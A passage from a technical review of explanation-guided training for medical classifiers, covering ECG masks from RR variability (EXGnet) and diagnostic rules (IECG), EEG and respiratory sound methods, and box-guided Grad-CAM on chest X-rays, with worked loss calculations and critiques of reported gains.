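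Correlation depends on the pattern of the map, not the size of its values, so it needs no target size for relevant gradients, just as HINT's rankings don't. The correlation also rises when scores outside the marked segments fall, so the loss encourages reliance on those segments and discourages reliance on the rest of the recording.

Showrav and colleagues add this guidance loss to three classification losses:

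total loss = 2 × L_ECG + 1 × L_features + 1 × L_joint + 0.2 × L_NCC

L_ECG is the classification loss of the network that reads the recording. L_features is the loss of a small second network that receives 17 measurements of the RR intervals, such as their mean and standard deviation. L_joint is the loss of a final layer that combines the two networks. The second network helps during training, after which the device can run the ECG network alone.

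With a guidance weight of 0.2, the guidance term always lies between −0.2 and 0.2. If the ECG network gives the correct class a probability of 10%, the classification term is 2 × 2.3 = 4.6, so the label affects the loss far more than the mask does. At a probability of 99%, the classification term is only 0.02. Once the network is confident and correct on most training recordings, training can reduce the total loss mainly by changing the explanation maps, so the maps can change a great deal while the diagnoses stay the same.

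Showrav and colleagues chose the weights and the mask value of 0.8 by experiment, and they do not mention using separate data to do so. If they compared settings on the recordings they later used for testing, the published accuracies are slightly too high.

### A large change in the maps and a small one in accuracy

Showrav and colleagues tested each version of the network by five-fold cross-validation, training on four fifths of a data set and testing on the remaining fifth until every part had served as the test set. To isolate the effect of guidance, they added it to a network without the mask or the 17 measurements. Sensitivity in the table is the share of a class's recordings that the network identifies, averaged over the classes.

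| Training | Chapman, accuracy (%) | Chapman, sensitivity (%) | Ningbo, accuracy (%) | Ningbo, sensitivity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 98.525 | 97.354 | 96.584 | 94.270 |
| Labels and guidance | 98.644 | 97.665 | 96.859 | 95.003 |
| Labels and 17 measurements | 98.585 | 97.527 | 96.828 | 95.009 |
| Labels, guidance and 17 measurements | 98.762 | 97.850 | 96.932 | 95.403 |

Guidance raised accuracy by 0.119 percentage points on Chapman and 0.275 on Ningbo. That is about 6 more recordings classified correctly out of 5,086, and 45 more out of 16,396. The unguided network made only about 75 errors on Chapman and 560 on Ningbo, so guidance removed roughly 8% of its errors on each data set. The unguided network was slightly less accurate than the best competing method on both data sets, and guidance made it slightly more accurate than that method.

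The maps changed far more, with the average correlation between map and mask rising from 0.018 to 0.684 on Chapman and from 0.081 to 0.919 on Ningbo. Showrav and colleagues take this as evidence that the guided network is more trustworthy, but the reasoning is partly circular because the maps were scored against the same mask used in training. The unguided network classified 98.5% of the Chapman recordings correctly even though its maps had almost no relation to the mask, so a correct diagnosis does not require a map that matches the mask.

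The accuracy gains from guidance are small compared with the variation between test sets. The complete network, with guidance and the 17 measurements, scored between 98.43% and 99.12% on the five parts of Chapman, and between 96.52% and 97.32% on those of Ningbo. The range is about six times the gain from guidance on Chapman and about three times the gain on Ningbo. It would be fairer to compare the guided and unguided networks on each part, since some parts are harder for both, but Showrav and colleagues report results for each part only for the complete network and its competitors.

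They also report no significance test for guidance, though they report one for the preceding step, a redesign of the convolutional layers that raised accuracy by 0.67 and 0.76 points (p < 0.001).

A test would require the number of recordings that guidance corrected and the number it newly misclassified. As a hypothetical example, if guidance corrected 30 Chapman recordings and misclassified 24, a gap of six or more would appear about half the time by chance, assuming each change was equally likely to be a correction or a new error. If it corrected 200 Ningbo recordings and misclassified 155, a gap of 45 or more would appear only about once in fifty times. These invented counts illustrate why the Ningbo result is the more credible of the two. Even for Ningbo, training the same network again from different random starting weights could change the number of errors, and repeated runs would be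 needed to measure by how much.

On Ningbo, average sensitivity rose by 0.73 points, much more than accuracy, which suggests that guidance helped mostly in the rarer classes. The two rarest are sinus arrhythmia and atrial fibrillation with flutter, and both often involve uneven RR intervals. If all 45 additional correctly classified recordings had come from the 1,232 with sinus arrhythmia, average sensitivity would have risen by 45 / 1,232 / 5, or 0.73 points. Other combinations of gains and losses could produce the same number, but one would expect a mask that marks uneven intervals to help with uneven rhythms.

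This benefit may depend little on which parts of the signal the network relies on. The 17 measurements, used without the mask, raised sensitivity on Ningbo by 0.74 points and accuracy by 0.24. Like the mask, they come from the RR intervals, so perhaps any extra information about rhythm during training helps. Adding guidance to a network that already had the measurements raised accuracy by a further 0.10 points, or about 17 more recordings classified correctly.

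Friedrich and colleagues' control with arbitrary masks would help separate these explanations. If masks shuffled between recordings gave the same gain, the position of the marks would not be the cause. Showrav and colleagues did not run this control. They also trained and tested within each data set, so their results don't show whether guidance helps under distribution shift, such as a move to another hospital.

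### What the mask leaves out

The program computes the mask without knowing the diagnosis, so a patient with atrial fibrillation and a patient with sinus arrhythmia get identical masks if their RR intervals are the same. The network still has to tell the two recordings apart. A cardiologist would look at the P waves, which are present in sinus arrhythmia and missing in fibrillation, but the mask was not designed to mark them.

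A network may learn to attend to P waves on its own. *Atrial Fibrillation and Atrial Flutter Detection Using Deep Learning* describes a network trained without guidance whose maps highlighted both irregular RR intervals and places where the P wave was absent, flattened or distorted. This evidence is modest because it comes from inspecting the maps, not from a score. If the finding is right, however, a mask built only from RR intervals could steer a network away from the P-wave changes it had correctly learned to use.

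The formula also has a weakness with regular rhythms, because it compares each interval only with the others in the same recording and has no fixed standard for what counts as irregular. Take intervals of 400, 400, 401, 399, 400 and 400 samples. Their mean is 400, and the third and fourth intervals differ from it by one sample, or two milliseconds. This is the largest difference in the recording, so both intervals get the value 1.0, as did the interval in the earlier example that was 300 milliseconds too long. If all the intervals were equal, the formula would divide zero by zero.

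In such a recording, the mask directs the network to measurement noise. The problem affects most of the data, because normal sinus rhythm, sinus bradycardia and sinus tachycardia make up about 82% of the Chapman recordings and 84% of the Ningbo ones. These three classes are distinguished by heart rate, which can be measured equally well from any few beats in the recording, so no segment deserves more weight than the others.

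In atrial fibrillation, by contrast, nearly every interval is irregular, but the mask marks only those that deviate more than average. The network would have to treat the remaining intervals as irrelevant, although a cardiologist judges the rhythm from all the intervals together.

The program also marks the segment around the middle of an interval, although a reader would compare the R peaks at its two ends to see that it is too long. In the worked example, the longest interval runs from sample 1,300 to sample 1,900, and the marked segment covers samples 1,501 to 1,750. That segment contains neither R peak and is mostly the flat line between beats. The segments marked for the other two irregular intervals contain no R peak either.

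The network can still match this mask because a position in its last layer depends on more than the 250 values beneath it. The convolutions in each block span up to 46 neighbouring positions, and the last layer has only 20 positions, so each one can in principle draw on most or all of the recording. The network could measure an interval from its R peaks and store the result in the middle. In that case, a high score for segment 7 would not show that the network used the signal there, and a cardiologist could not tell from the map which waves led to the diagnosis.

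Showrav and colleagues did not compare their masks with cardiologists' markings, so their claim that the network learns to focus as a cardiologist does rests on the general importance of RR variability. They acknowledge that complex arrhythmias have other signs, including absent P waves, a raised ST segment (the stretch between the QRS complex and the T wave) and the position of the T wave. They expect that cardiologists would have to mark these by hand, though a program could derive some of the marks from diagnostic rules.

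Errors in the labels make the small accuracy gain even harder to interpret. The complete network classified 154 Ningbo recordings labelled sinus arrhythmia as normal rhythm, and 112 labelled normal as sinus arrhythmia. These 266 recordings are over half of its roughly 500 errors. When Showrav and colleagues examined examples, some recordings labelled normal looked more irregular than others labelled sinus arrhythmia. One recording labelled normal had a heart rate of about 120 beats per minute, which would ordinarily count as tachycardia. Some of the network's "errors" may therefore be correct readings, and a gain of 45 recordings is small compared with this uncertainty.

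### Earlier ECG work and the problem of masks for brain signals

Ross and colleagues used explanations to guide training in 2017, with images and other data, although Showrav and colleagues write that they know of no study before their own that did so. For ECGs, *ECG classification based on guided attention mechanism* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Computer Methods and Programs in Biomedicine*) had already described a method that guides a network's attention. Showrav and colleagues add a mask that a program can compute for tens of thousands of recordings from RR variability alone.

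Guidance of this kind appears to be rare for other signals from the body. For the electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, researchers have used explanations in training without a clinical mask. Guo, Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *XAIguiFormer*, trained a transformer to identify brain disorders from the relations between electrodes in different frequency bands. The data pass through the transformer twice. After the first pass, a program scores the importance of the transformer's internal values with DeepLift, an attribution method that compares a network's response to an input with its response to a reference input. In the second pass, these scores replace the values from which the transformer computes its attention. Training then minimises

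loss = (1 − α) × L_first + α × L_second

where L_first and L_second are the classification losses of the two passes and α sets their balance. Guo and colleagues report better performance than all the methods they compared it with. But both losses measure only whether the label is right, so no medical knowledge enters through the explanation. If the first pass relied on a shortcut, such as muscle activity in patients with one disorder, the explanation could concentrate the second pass on the same shortcut.

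Masks for EEG may be rare because specialists often can't say what a good map would look like. *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* (2026) applied layer-wise relevance propagation to transformers trained on several EEG tasks. One task was to detect heartbeats, which leave a trace in the EEG. The relevance was consistently concentrated at an electrode low on the back of the head, which was easy to accept. Another task was to predict whether an emotion was pleasant or unpleasant. Those maps were also consistent, but only one of the relevant electrodes appeared in earlier research on the subject, and most were close to the muscles of the face and neck. The network might have relied on facial tension or an unfamiliar brain signal, and researchers couldn't tell which from the maps.

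Researchers do know some of what an EEG network should ignore. In motor imagery experiments, volunteers imagine a movement after a cue appears on a screen, and a network predicts which movement they imagined. *Visual cues in MI-BCI induce biases in EEG classification models* compared recordings that included the cue's appearance with recordings that began later. Including it raised the accuracy of one network, DeepConvNet, by 12.6% on one data set and 5.4% on another. A second network, REVE, gained 8.9% and 5.3%. These gains suggest that the networks relied partly on the brain's response to the cue instead of the imagined movement.

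*Visual cues in MI-BCI induce biases in EEG classification models* also tested DeepConvNet on the first data set without the electrodes most likely to pick up that response. Including the cue still raised accuracy by 9.2%, so a mask over those electrodes would not have removed the shortcut. Since the time of the cue is known, researchers can cut it out of the recording without an attribution map.

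Researchers can prevent shortcuts in space as well as time by giving the network only the relevant electrodes. *Towards Optimising EEG Decoding using Post-hoc Explanations and Domain Knowledge* (2024) trained a network to recognise real and imagined movements. It scored 72.60% with all electrodes, and restricting the input to those relevant to movement lowered accuracy by 1.75%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Grad-CAM showed that the two networks relied on very different features. As with EXGnet, the features a network used could apparently change a great deal with little effect on accuracy. Restricting the input also prevents the network from relying on the other electrodes, whereas a guidance loss only discourages this.

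### Heart and lung sounds

The structure of heart sounds would suit masks. Each beat produces two sounds, S1 and S2, as different valves close, and murmurs occur in the intervals between them. As *A recurrent neural network and parallel hidden Markov model algorithm* explains, many classifiers first divide the recording into these phases so that later steps can focus on the parts that matter for diagnosis. This uses the same kind of knowledge as a mask of relevant regions, but applies it before classification instead of in the loss.

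*Are Artificial Intelligence Models Listening Like Cardiologists?* points out that automatic methods for making this division can be inconsistent on noisy recordings and on those from patients with disease. Masks computed from the division would inherit its mistakes. EXGnet's masks have a similar weakness, because they depend on software that finds the R peaks. If the software misses one peak, two ordinary intervals become one very long interval, and the mask marks that interval as highly relevant.

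The usual lung-sound annotations mark the start and end of each breath and label it as containing crackles, wheezes, both or neither. They don't mark when each sound occurs, so they would not support a mask of individual events. *RespFocus* (2026) therefore builds in knowledge of how long the sounds last. The network detects a crackle from the single highest score in the breath because crackles are brief, and combines several of the highest scores to detect a wheeze, which lasts longer.

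Suppose a breath has 20 positions, and one scores 0.9 for a crackle while the others score 0.1. The average is only 0.14, which would hide the crackle, but the maximum is 0.9. For a wheeze, a single high score is more likely to come from a microphone click. If the network averages the five highest scores, the result is 0.26, so the click has little effect. A real wheeze that scores 0.7 at eight positions still gives 0.7.

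*Clinically Informed Acoustic-Aware Attribute Modeling for Respiratory Sound Classification* (2026) uses a similar division, with one branch for brief crackles and another for sustained wheezes. A logical rule then combines their outputs into the four categories. Both designs let the network locate the evidence itself, so they avoid the risk of a mask that marks the wrong place. But they protect less against shortcuts, because a brief noise that happens to accompany crackles in the training data could produce the highest score just as a crackle would.

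## Guiding a transformer's attention with ECG diagnostic rules

EXGnet's masks don't depend on the diagnosis, but the part of the signal a cardiologist checks does: the PR interval for first-degree atrioventricular block, and the width of the QRS complex for a bundle branch block. In *IECG*, Nguyen and colleagues derive masks of relevant regions from textbook rules and the diagnoses reported for each recording.

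The guidance takes place during pretraining, when a network learns from a large general collection before it is adapted to a particular task. The collection, MIMIC-IV-ECG, has over 800,000 ten-second recordings from about 160,000 patients. A program can mark all of these recordings, which would be too many for cardiologists to mark by hand.

*MINA* (Hong, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) had already used medical knowledge to shape a network's attention. Its network detects atrial fibrillation and computes attention weights partly from simple measurements, such as how sharply the voltage changes and how much it varies within a segment. These measurements are extra inputs, so the network can learn to ignore them, and a program has to compute them for every new recording. IECG needs its rules only during training, when the guidance loss penalises attention that deviates from them.

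### From a diagnosis to a mask

The program first filters out noise. A separate network then finds the waves by labeling each point in the signal as part of a P wave, a QRS complex, a T wave or none of these. On annotated test recordings, its F1 score was 99.9% for locating the start of the QRS complex and 96.7% for the start of the P wave. Two existing programs scored about 85% on the P wave.

The program then measures the waves and the intervals between them and flags any that break a rule. Nguyen and colleagues took the rules from LITFL's ECG library and checked them with clinical experts.

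| Part of the ECG | The program flags it if |
|---|---|
| P wave | it is missing, lasts over 120 ms, is too tall or points the wrong way |
| PR interval | it is above 200 ms or below 120 ms |
| QRS complex | it lasts over 120 ms or has an abnormal shape |
| QT interval, corrected for heart rate | it is above 440 ms or below 350 ms |
| ST segment | it is raised by over 0.1 mV (0.05 mV in V2 and V3) or lowered by over 0.5 mV |
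| T wave | it is taller than 0.5 mV in limb leads or 1.0 mV in chest leads, or upside down |

The QT interval runs from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave. It shortens as the heart speeds up, so the program divides it by the square root of the preceding RR interval.

The published limits for the ST segment look wrong in two places. The rules require less elevation in V2 and V3 than in other leads, whereas clinicians usually require more, because healthy people often have some elevation there. The rules also require ten times as much depression as the roughly 0.05 mV that clinicians usually treat as abnormal. A program with these limits would flag many healthy ST segments and miss most of the depressions that suggest a poor blood supply to the heart.

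Finally, the program keeps only the flags that fit the reported diagnosis, using a lookup method that *TolerantECG* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2025) introduced for an earlier model. The method uses a database of diagnoses and their waveform criteria, copied from the LITFL library. A language model converts each diagnosis into a list of numbers, and phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers. The program converts the reported diagnosis in the same way and retrieves the criteria of the closest entry if the similarity exceeds a threshold.

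This lookup often fails. When Nguyen and colleagues tried every diagnostic label in MIMIC-IV-ECG, only 20.18% had a match. Many labels describe a feature of the ECG instead of naming a disease. "Prolonged PR interval", for example, has no entry, and the closest one was for R wave peak time, an unrelated measurement. When there is no match, the program relies on the words in the label. It keeps flags on the PR interval if the label mentions that interval, and it concentrates on the ST segment and T wave if the label mentions infarction. It uses words such as "inferior" and "anterior" to select particular leads. Because the 20.18% counts distinct labels, the share of recordings that depend on this cruder method may be higher or lower than the share of labels that do.

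In an invented recording from a patient with first-degree block and a regular heart rate of 60 beats per minute, a P wave in lead II starts at 0.80 seconds and the QRS complex starts at 1.04 seconds. The PR interval is 240 milliseconds, so the program flags it. The program also flags a tall T wave in the same beat. The report gives first-degree block as the only diagnosis, and its criterion concerns only the PR interval, so the program keeps the PR flag and drops the T-wave flag.

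The transformer divides each lead into 100 tokens of 0.1 seconds, for a total of 1,200 tokens across the twelve leads. A token counts as relevant if any part of it lies in a flagged region. The PR interval in the example overlaps three tokens, which cover 0.8 to 1.1 seconds, so the mask also includes the first 60 milliseconds of the QRS complex. With ten beats and the same flags in every lead, the mask marks 3 × 10 × 12 = 360 tokens.

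Atrial fibrillation needs a special step because there is no P wave for the program to measure. Where it finds no P wave between a T wave and the next QRS complex, it inserts a pseudo P wave in the third quarter of the gap and flags it. If the T wave ends at 2.0 seconds and the QRS complex starts at 2.4, the flag covers 2.2 to 2.3 seconds.

This step could fail if the segmentation network misclassified small fibrillatory waves as P waves, because the program would then insert nothing. The rules also omit irregular RR intervals, which are the only evidence in EXGnet's mask. Each method therefore covers only one of the two main signs of atrial fibrillation.

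### Comparing the mask with attention rollout

Before the comparison, the program turns the mask into proportions that add up to 1. Each of the 360 marked tokens in the example gets a share of 1/360, and the others get 0. The attribution map is the CLS row of the attention rollout. The guidance loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of proportions is from another:

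guidance loss = Σₙ pₙ log(pₙ / Aₙ)

Here pₙ is the mask's share for token n, and Aₙ is the rollout map's share for the same token. Tokens with a mask share of 0 add nothing to the sum.

Suppose there are four tokens and the mask marks the first two, so p = (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). This example ignores the CLS token's attention to itself. If attention is uniform, each marked token adds 0.5 × log(0.5 / 0.25), and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If the marked tokens get 0.4 each, the loss falls to log(0.5 / 0.4), or 0.223.

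| Attention on the four tokens | Share on marked tokens | Guidance loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 50% | 0.693 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 80% | 0.223 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 80% | 0.636 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 100% | 0 |

Attention on unmarked tokens raises the loss indirectly, because it leaves less for the marked ones. The loss also depends on how attention is divided among the marked tokens. Attention of 0.7 and 0.1 on the marked tokens gives almost three times the loss of 0.4 and 0.4, although the total attention is the same. The loss is lowest when attention is spread evenly over every marked token. In the example recording, this means attending equally to every PR interval in every lead, although a cardiologist could often recognise first-degree block from a few beats in one lead.

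The default guidance weight is 0.5. If the program cannot build a mask for a recording, training uses only the two losses based on the written reports.

### A large gain in localisation and little change in classification

Nguyen and colleagues tested the maps using expert annotations that were not used in training. The annotations came from *Multi-scale Cross-restoration Framework for Electrocardiogram Anomaly Detection* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2023), for which two experienced cardiologists marked the abnormal points in 400 recordings from PTB-XL, a public ECG collection. The test used the 190 abnormal recordings among them.

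They measured localisation by AUROC (also called AUC), which here is the chance that a random marked point scores higher in the map than a random unmarked one. Guessing would give 50%. To measure classification, they froze the pretrained network, trained a single layer on top of it with PTB-XL's labels, and averaged the AUROC over the diagnostic categories.

| Guidance weight | Localisation, AUROC (%) | Classification on the marked set, AUROC (%) | Classification on PTB-XL, AUROC (%) |
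|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.33 | 89.41 | 92.14 |
| 0.5 | 75.55 | 89.09 | 92.03 |
| 1.0 | 75.31 | 89.38 | 92.61 |

At the default weight of 0.5, guidance raised localisation by 14 points and lowered classification performance by 0.32 and 0.11 points. Both losses are smaller than the margins of variation Nguyen and colleagues report for the guided network (0.49 and 0.23). Doubling the weight gave the best result on PTB-XL, 0.47 points above the unguided network.

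An appendix gives different figures for the unguided network, 90.87% on the marked set and 92.42% on PTB-XL. If these are right, guidance at the default weight lowered performance on the marked set by 1.8 points, and the gain on PTB-XL at the higher weight shrinks to 0.2 points. On either set of figures, the large improvement in the maps brought little or no improvement in diagnosis.

The localisation score is good but not far ahead of other methods. Jiang and colleagues built a network specifically to find abnormalities. It learns to restore hidden parts of normal ECGs and treats large errors in restoring a new recording as signs of disease. Nguyen and colleagues measured its localisation AUROC at 71.62%, but Jiang and colleagues had reported 74.7%. IECG's lead may therefore be less than one percentage point, although the two figures may not come from exactly the same recordings.

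The diagnostic rules alone scored 70.13% on the test recordings. The guided network scored higher, although the rules had supplied its masks and it did not receive the diagnosis. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that it learned to generalise beyond the rules. However, AUROC also favours the network's graded scores over a mask of only zeros and ones. A mask that found half of the marked points and wrongly flagged 10% of the others would score (1 + 0.5 − 0.1) / 2, or 70%. A graded map with the same strongest regions could score higher by ranking the remaining marked points above most unmarked ones.

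The cardiologists' marks also have gaps. In one recording with left bundle branch block and first-degree block, they had marked the wide QRS complexes but not the long PR intervals. The network highlighted both, and highlighting the PR intervals lowered its score. A perfect score would show only that the map agrees with cardiologists, not that the network uses the highlighted regions. Nguyen and colleagues used insertion and deletion tests to check whether it does, and the results were mixed.

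Guided image networks show a similar pattern. *CAMAL* (Hundal, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used masks of relevant regions to guide Grad-CAM maps on breast ultrasound scans and on photographs of pets and flowers. It compared accurate masks with rough ones from a general-purpose vision-language model. For one network on the breast scans, the overlap between the map and the true region was 33.8% with accurate masks and 2.2% with rough ones, but the network's accuracy differed little, at 83.8% and 82.1%. Accurate masks gave higher accuracy in only nine of 18 combinations of network and data set.

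However, the accurate masks raised accuracy in 16 of the 18 combinations compared with no guidance. Any extra constraint on the network might produce some of that benefit, since the rough masks did about as well. Miao, Gokul and colleagues (2022), in *Prior Knowledge-Guided Attention in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, also found a benefit from guiding attention during pretraining on chest X-rays. Their network located the lungs and heart far better than one with ordinary pretraining, and its AUC for chest diseases was 2.2 points higher.

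### Guiding the last layer or the whole network

Nguyen and colleagues also trained a version in which the guidance loss uses only the CLS token's attention in the last of the transformer's twelve layers. This is simpler than rollout, but by the last layer each token may contain information from other parts of the recording.

Suppose a network has two layers. In the first layer, token B attends only to token A, and the CLS token attends only to itself. In the second, the CLS token attends only to B. The last layer's map gives 100% to B. Rollout gives 25% to A, 25% to B and 50% to the CLS token, because it counts both what B received from A and what each token kept. If the mask marked only B, the loss on the last layer's map would be zero, even though half of what the CLS token received from B came from A.

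Abnar and Zuidema found evidence of this mixing in their six-layer language network. The rank correlation between the CLS token's raw attention and the measured importance of each word fell from 0.69 in the first layer to 0.10 in the second and −0.11 in the third.

In IECG, guiding the rollout gave better localisation than guiding the last layer (75.55% against 73.94%). Guiding the last layer gave slightly better classification, with 90.03% against 89.09% on the marked set and 92.21% against 92.04% on PTB-XL. The choice therefore depends on whether localisation or classification matters more.

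Guiding the last layer has also worked for text. *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Stacey, Belinkov and Rei, 2021) trained a transformer to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The words people used to explain the correct answers served as a mask of relevant words. Each layer has several attention heads, which compute separate attention matrices. Guiding three heads in the last layer raised accuracy from 89.77% to 90.17%, averaged over 25 training runs, and guiding earlier layers worked less well. Accuracy rose more on two test sets from a different collection, by 0.84 and 0.91 percentage points.

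Stacey and colleagues then shuffled the marks among the words, and accuracy fell to 89.50%, below the unguided network, so their gain depended on marking the right words. A useful control for IECG would be a mask that marks every wave in every recording, whatever the diagnosis. It would separate the localisation gain due to the diagnostic rules from the gain due to attending to heartbeats instead of the flat signal between them.

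Guiding every attention head may be a mistake. *Hierarchy-Aware and Anatomy-Guided Learning for Lung Ultrasound Video Classification* (Almsouti, Mecharbat et al., 2026) used masks of the pleural line, which marks the lung's surface and is where doctors look first. Its transformer has twelve layers with six heads each.

| Guided part of the network | F1, averaged over classes (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 62.8 |
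| Three heads in layer 8 | 65.7 |
| Three heads in layer 12 | 65.2 |
| All six heads in layer 12 | 62.8 |

Almsouti and colleagues suggest that the unguided heads can still find evidence away from the pleural line. The best version outperformed the unguided network on all five parts of the data, but the p-value was 0.0625, the lowest their test can give with five comparisons. Nguyen and colleagues average all twelve heads of each layer before they compute the rollout, so their guidance applies to every head. Guiding only some heads might preserve more of IECG's accuracy.

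### Rare conditions and multiple diagnoses

Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may miss rare conditions, as well as abnormalities that depend on a patient's age or sex. A recording without a mask does little harm, because training omits the guidance loss for it, but an incomplete mask is worse. If a patient has first-degree block and a rare condition that the rules don't cover, the mask marks only the PR intervals. The guidance loss then discourages attention to the signs of the rare condition, even though the report names that condition.

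When a report lists several diagnoses, the program combines their regions into one mask and compares it with the single rollout map. In the recording with left bundle branch block and first-degree block, the map highlighted the QRS complexes and PR intervals, but it could not show which region supported which diagnosis. If the network had also wrongly diagnosed an infarction, that diagnosis would have had the same map. Nguyen and colleagues hope to link regions to individual diagnoses, which would require a separate map for each.

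## Guidance from expert annotations on medical images

Radiologists who annotate X-rays usually draw a box around each abnormality and name it. Researchers can therefore guide a network's evidence for each finding separately, which IECG's single map per recording does not allow. Such annotations are common for images but rare for ECGs. *A World Model of Radiologist Reading for Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) describes how researchers also create expert masks by tracking where radiologists look and converting their gaze into heatmaps, though this usually discards the order of their gaze.

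### One map for each finding

An X-ray may show both an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) and fluid around a lung (pleural effusion). If training compared a single map with all the boxes at once, the network could base its diagnosis of an enlarged heart on the fluid without penalty. *Learning from the Right Regions* (Faruqui and Dubey, 2026) therefore computes a separate Grad-CAM map for every finding that is present and has at least one box.

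The program rescales each map to run from 0 to 1 and keeps only values of 0.5 or more. It then merges the boxes for that finding into a mask of the relevant region, at the resolution of the map. The penalty for image n and finding c is the share of the remaining evidence that lies outside the mask:

ℓ(n, c) = 1 − Σ G(i, j) M(i, j) / Σ G(i, j)

G holds the values the program kept, M is 1 inside the boxes and 0 outside, and both sums run over all positions in the map. In the following invented map for cardiomegaly, the bold cells lie inside the box around the heart.

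| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Row 2 | 0.2 | **0.6** | **0.9** | **0.3** |
| Row 3 | 0.1 | **0.5** | **1.0** | **0.4** |
| Row 4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Five values are at least 0.5, and they sum to 3.8. The four inside the box sum to 3.0, so the penalty is 0.8 / 3.8 = 0.21. If the 0.8 in the bottom left corner were in the box for pleural effusion, using one mask for both findings would reduce the penalty to zero, and training would not correct this mistake.

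The guidance loss averages the penalties within each finding and then across findings:

guidance loss = (1/|C|) Σ_c (1/|I_c|) Σ_n ℓ(n, c)

C is the set of annotated findings in the training batch, and I_c is the set of images annotated for finding c. If three images with cardiomegaly have penalties of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and one with pulmonary fibrosis has a penalty of 0.8, the plain average is 0.35. Averaging within each finding first, and then across findings, gives (0.2 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.5, so the fibrosis image counts as much as the three cardiomegaly images together. Absent findings contribute nothing, so if the network wrongly reports a nodule, only the classification loss corrects it.

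Guidance through Grad-CAM normally needs second derivatives. Faruqui and Dubey compute these for a convolutional network, but for three transformers they treat the channel weights as constants. This saves computation, but the guidance loss then directly trains only the layers that produce the features in the map, not the later layers that turn those features into diagnoses.

### Whether evidence should fill the box

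A rectangle around a lesion also contains healthy tissue. A network required to find evidence throughout the rectangle would learn to treat healthy tissue as a sign of disease, so Faruqui and Dubey require only that the evidence stay inside it.

Other guidance losses do require the map to fill the mask. Wang, Uddin and Santosh (2026), in *Expert-Guided Explainable Few-Shot Learning with Active Sample Selection for Medical Image Analysis*, use the Dice loss, which compares the overlap between map G and mask M with their combined size:

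Dice loss = 1 − 2|G ∩ M| / (|G| + |M|)

Hossain, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning To Focus*, use a weaker constraint than either of the previous two methods. Their loss is the average map value outside the mask minus the average inside, or zero if the inside average is at least as high. They want to let the network use surrounding tissue that may help the diagnosis.

The table shows the three losses for the invented map and for three simpler maps with the same six-cell box. For the Dice loss, the overlap is the sum of the map's values inside the box.

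| Map | Share outside the box | Dice loss | Outside average minus inside average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invented map above | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 1 in a single cell inside the box, 0 elsewhere | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 1 in all six cells of the box, 0 elsewhere | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in a single cell outside the box, 0 elsewhere | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

When an expert draws a large box around a small lesion, the second map could be exactly right, but the Dice loss still penalises it heavily. This is less of a problem when experts trace the lesion's outline. The loss used by Hossain and colleagues allows the misplaced evidence in the first map, and that evidence may be either a useful sign or a shortcut.

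Hossain and colleagues compared their loss with Dice guidance on six sets of medical images, using three networks on each. Dice guidance raised accuracy over ordinary training in eight of the 18 combinations, lowered it in eight and left it unchanged in two. It helped all three networks on X-rays of bone tumours and harmed all three on photographs of skin lesions. Their own loss raised accuracy in all 18. But the two methods also used different classification losses and different masks, from radiologists for Dice guidance and from a general segmentation model for theirs, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these differences.

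### Fourteen findings and four networks

Faruqui and Dubey tested their method on 15,000 chest X-rays from VinDr-CXR, a public collection in which radiologists drew boxes around 14 types of findings. They used 12,000 for training and 1,500 each for validation and testing. EfficientNet-B1 is the convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, ViT-B/32 and Swin-B are transformers. The two ViT models cut the image into patches 16 or 32 pixels wide, while Swin-B computes attention within small windows.

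Their main focus score is the share of the whole Grad-CAM map that falls inside the boxes for a given finding. For the invented map, the score is 3.7 / 5.8, or 0.64. They measured classification by micro-F1, which pools the yes-or-no decisions for all findings before computing F1, and by mean average precision, which measures how well the network ranks images for each finding.

| Network | Share inside boxes, unguided | Share inside boxes, guidance weight 0.1 | Share inside boxes, guidance weight 1 | Micro-F1, unguided | Micro-F1, guidance weight 1 | Mean average precision, unguided | Mean average precision, guidance weight 1 |
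|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 | 0.140 | 0.553 | 0.625 | 0.690 | 0.692 | 0.635 | 0.669 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.052 | 0.433 | 0.551 | 0.617 | 0.654 | 0.506 | 0.575 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.060 | 0.422 | 0.403 | 0.632 | 0.618 | 0.539 | 0.535 |
| Swin-B | 0.095 | 0.446 | 0.570 | 0.683 | 0.699 | 0.621 | 0.666 |

Most of the improvement in focus came at the smallest guidance weight. For EfficientNet-B1, a weight of 0.1 produced 85% of the gain from a weight of 1, and for ViT-B/32 it produced a better map than the larger weight. There was therefore little reason to use a strong penalty. At a weight of 1, ViT-B/32 found more of the abnormalities (69% instead of 59%), but the share of its positive findings that were correct fell from 68% to 56%.

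The changes in classification are harder to interpret because Faruqui and Dubey trained each network only once at each weight. Micro-F1 varied by 0.02 to 0.04 among the guided versions of the same network, so EfficientNet-B1's gain of 0.002 is negligible, and even ViT-B/16's gain of 0.037 could be partly luck. The gains in mean average precision are more encouraging, since three of the four networks improved by 0.034 to 0.069, but repeated runs are needed to tell whether these gains are reliable.

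Overall accuracy is a poor measure of performance on these data because 1,060 of the 1,500 test images show none of the 14 findings. A network that never reported a finding would get every label right on 70.7% of images. ViT-B/16 reached 71.5% without guidance and 73.6% with it.

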